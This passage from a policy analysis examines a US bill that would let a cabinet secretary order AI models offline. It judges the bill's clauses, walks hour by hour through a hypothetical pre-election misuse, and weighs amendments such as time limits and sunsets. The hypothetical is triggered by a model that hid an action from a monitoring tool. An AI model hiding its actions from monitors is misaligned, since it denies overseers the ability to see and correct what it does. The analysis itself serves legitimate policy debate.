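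The clause requires companies to have this ability, and the secretary could order them to use it only after a covered incident. But once every large developer has built the tool, he could also informally send companies a list of names, and a company that feared his next order might comply.

Under the bill, nonpublic information that companies submit is exempt from federal, state and local open-records laws. This hides reports of unrepaired flaws from attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from checking whether the government let a friendly company's model stay online after it did what got another model shut down. Hugging Face's chief executive wants mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents but stopped short of supporting the bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*.

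The exemption does not stop the department from sharing the information with police or immigration officials. The secretary could also subpoena documents, and after an order he could audit a system's telemetry, the data it records about its own operation. The bill does not define telemetry, so the term could include what users asked the model.

The next table judges the remaining clauses under both kinds of government.

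| Clause | Under an honest government | Under a hostile government |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation with two officials | Adds expertise after a few phone calls | Little protection: the president appoints both, and neither has to agree |
| Fines of up to $20 million a day | Make refusal expensive even for a large developer | A company with $500 million in revenue could owe a year's revenue in 25 days, though the department must first offer a hearing |
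| Orders with no end date | Keep a model offline until the company has repaired it | Last until the secretary withdraws them or a court steps in |
| Reconsideration that does not suspend the order | Keeps a dangerous model offline while officials check the evidence | The secretary can refuse by staying silent for five days, without giving reasons |
| Report to Congress | Creates a record that lawmakers can study | Has no deadline and leads to no vote |
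| Review in the D.C. Circuit | Sends every case to one court | Judges would normally rely on the file officials compiled, so a bad motive is harder to prove |
| No end date for the Act | Avoids a gap in protection | Gives every later government the power |

### One misuse, hour by hour

Suppose a developer has reported that its model hid an action from a monitoring tool. Two months later, at 6 p.m. on the Thursday before a Tuesday election, a hostile secretary declares this a covered incident. He orders the developer to suspend the accounts of a newspaper and an opposition campaign because, he says, both are likely to break the terms of service.

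| Time | What happens | Who could halt the order |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0, Thursday 6 p.m. | The secretary issues the order | Only the executive branch |
| Hour 2 | The developer suspends the accounts and tells both customers | Nobody outside; the developer could have refused and risked fines |
| Hour 15, Friday 9 a.m. | The developer files an emergency motion in the D.C. Circuit | The judges, perhaps the same day |
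| Hour 48, Saturday 6 p.m. | The time to ask for reconsideration runs out | The judges, if the developer has sued |
| Hour 122, Tuesday 8 p.m. | The polls close | The judges, but too late for the campaign |
| Day 30 | The court rules, if it takes as long as it did over Anthropic's request in the spring | The judges |

No outside body could therefore halt the order for about a day, even if the developer sued at once and the judges acted immediately. The developer would have a strong case, because cutting off a newspaper is a disproportionate response to something a model hid two months earlier.

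Asking the secretary to reconsider could lengthen the delay. When a company has asked an agency to reconsider an order, the D.C. Circuit generally treats the order as not yet final for that company and dismisses its lawsuit as premature. If the developer petitioned the secretary at hour 1 and he did not reply, his silence would become a refusal at hour 121, and the developer could then sue, an hour before the polls closed.

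The newspaper would be in an even weaker position, because the bill lets only the company that received the order seek review in the D.C. Circuit. If the developer chose not to sue, the newspaper would have to find another legal route and show that it had standing.

### Amendments and what they would cost

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) write in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use AI kill switches, what they would shut off and when. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a shutdown mechanism but leave it mainly with the developers, according to Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026). A hostile government would then inherit much less power, but companies racing one another to build stronger models would control the last safeguard.

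If Congress wants the government to have the power, it could narrow H.R. 9917 in these ways:

| Amendment | Cost in a real emergency |
|---|---|
| Let the secretary propose wider coverage, but require Congress to enact it | A dangerous developer below the threshold stays out of reach until Congress votes |
| Allow account suspensions only for users directly involved in the incident, and delete the reference to terms of service | Officials may miss an accomplice they have not yet identified |
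| Require serious harm, or evidence that it is imminent, from an incident in the past 30 days | Officials may have to wait when a model hides something but nobody knows why |
| End each order after 72 hours unless a judge extends it, and bar repeat orders on the same facts | Government lawyers must present evidence while engineers are still investigating, and a judge may put a dangerous model back online |
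| Let affected customers challenge an order, and let a developer sue while it waits for reconsideration | More lawsuits occupy the people handling the emergency |
| Publish each order with a list of similar incidents and what officials did about them | Attackers may learn from the list, so some details must go in a classified annex |
| Bar other agencies from using the records without a judge's order, and exclude users' conversations from audits | Police take longer to find a person who directed the attack |
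| Make the Act the only way to order an AI model offline | Officials have no fallback if a danger does not fit the definition |

The time limit matters most. If the order in the example had expired after seven days, like an emergency wiretap, it would have lasted until two days after the election. A 72-hour limit would have ended it on Sunday evening. To reduce the risk of releasing a dangerous model too early, the first extension could require only credible evidence of danger, with stronger proof needed after two weeks.

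Congress could also make an order end, rather than continue, if the secretary does not answer a request for reconsideration within five days. Another House bill, the American AI Security Act, has a similar rule. Introduced on November 10, it would require a National Security Agency review before a company releases a powerful model, but would permit release if the government did not finish in time, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Letting a missed deadline decide the outcome is riskier for a shutdown order, because the model has already been involved in an incident. An understaffed agency could miss the deadline by accident, so officials might need to be allowed one short extension if they give written reasons.

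Someone other than the secretary could confirm that an incident had occurred. One candidate is the board that the ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill from House Republicans, would create to investigate major cyber and AI incidents. The board could open a case only by majority vote and would publish its selection criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. But CISA would house the board, and the secretary would act through CISA's director, so Congress would need to put the board elsewhere. Officials could act without the board's confirmation for the first 72 hours while it met.

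The Act should also expire unless Congress renews it. At a rate of one serious misuse in 76 years, the chance of another is about 6 percent over five years and 23 percent over twenty. A five-year sunset would remove most of the twenty-year risk if Congress let the power lapse, and would give opponents a chance to demand limits if Congress wanted to keep it. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, lapsed in June 2026 after seven Republicans voted against renewal. Jim Himes, a supporter of Section 702 and the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans in November to renew it before Democrats took control, because the next Congress would pass a "very different" version, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). If the AI power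 lapsed, officials would have only export letters and the Defense Production Act, or nothing if Congress had closed those routes.

Two further changes would help an honest government without giving a hostile one much more power. The bill could require companies to report an incident within a day if it is still in progress. Its revenue test could also count a developer's whole AI business, so that the bill covers the developer's newest model from the day of release.
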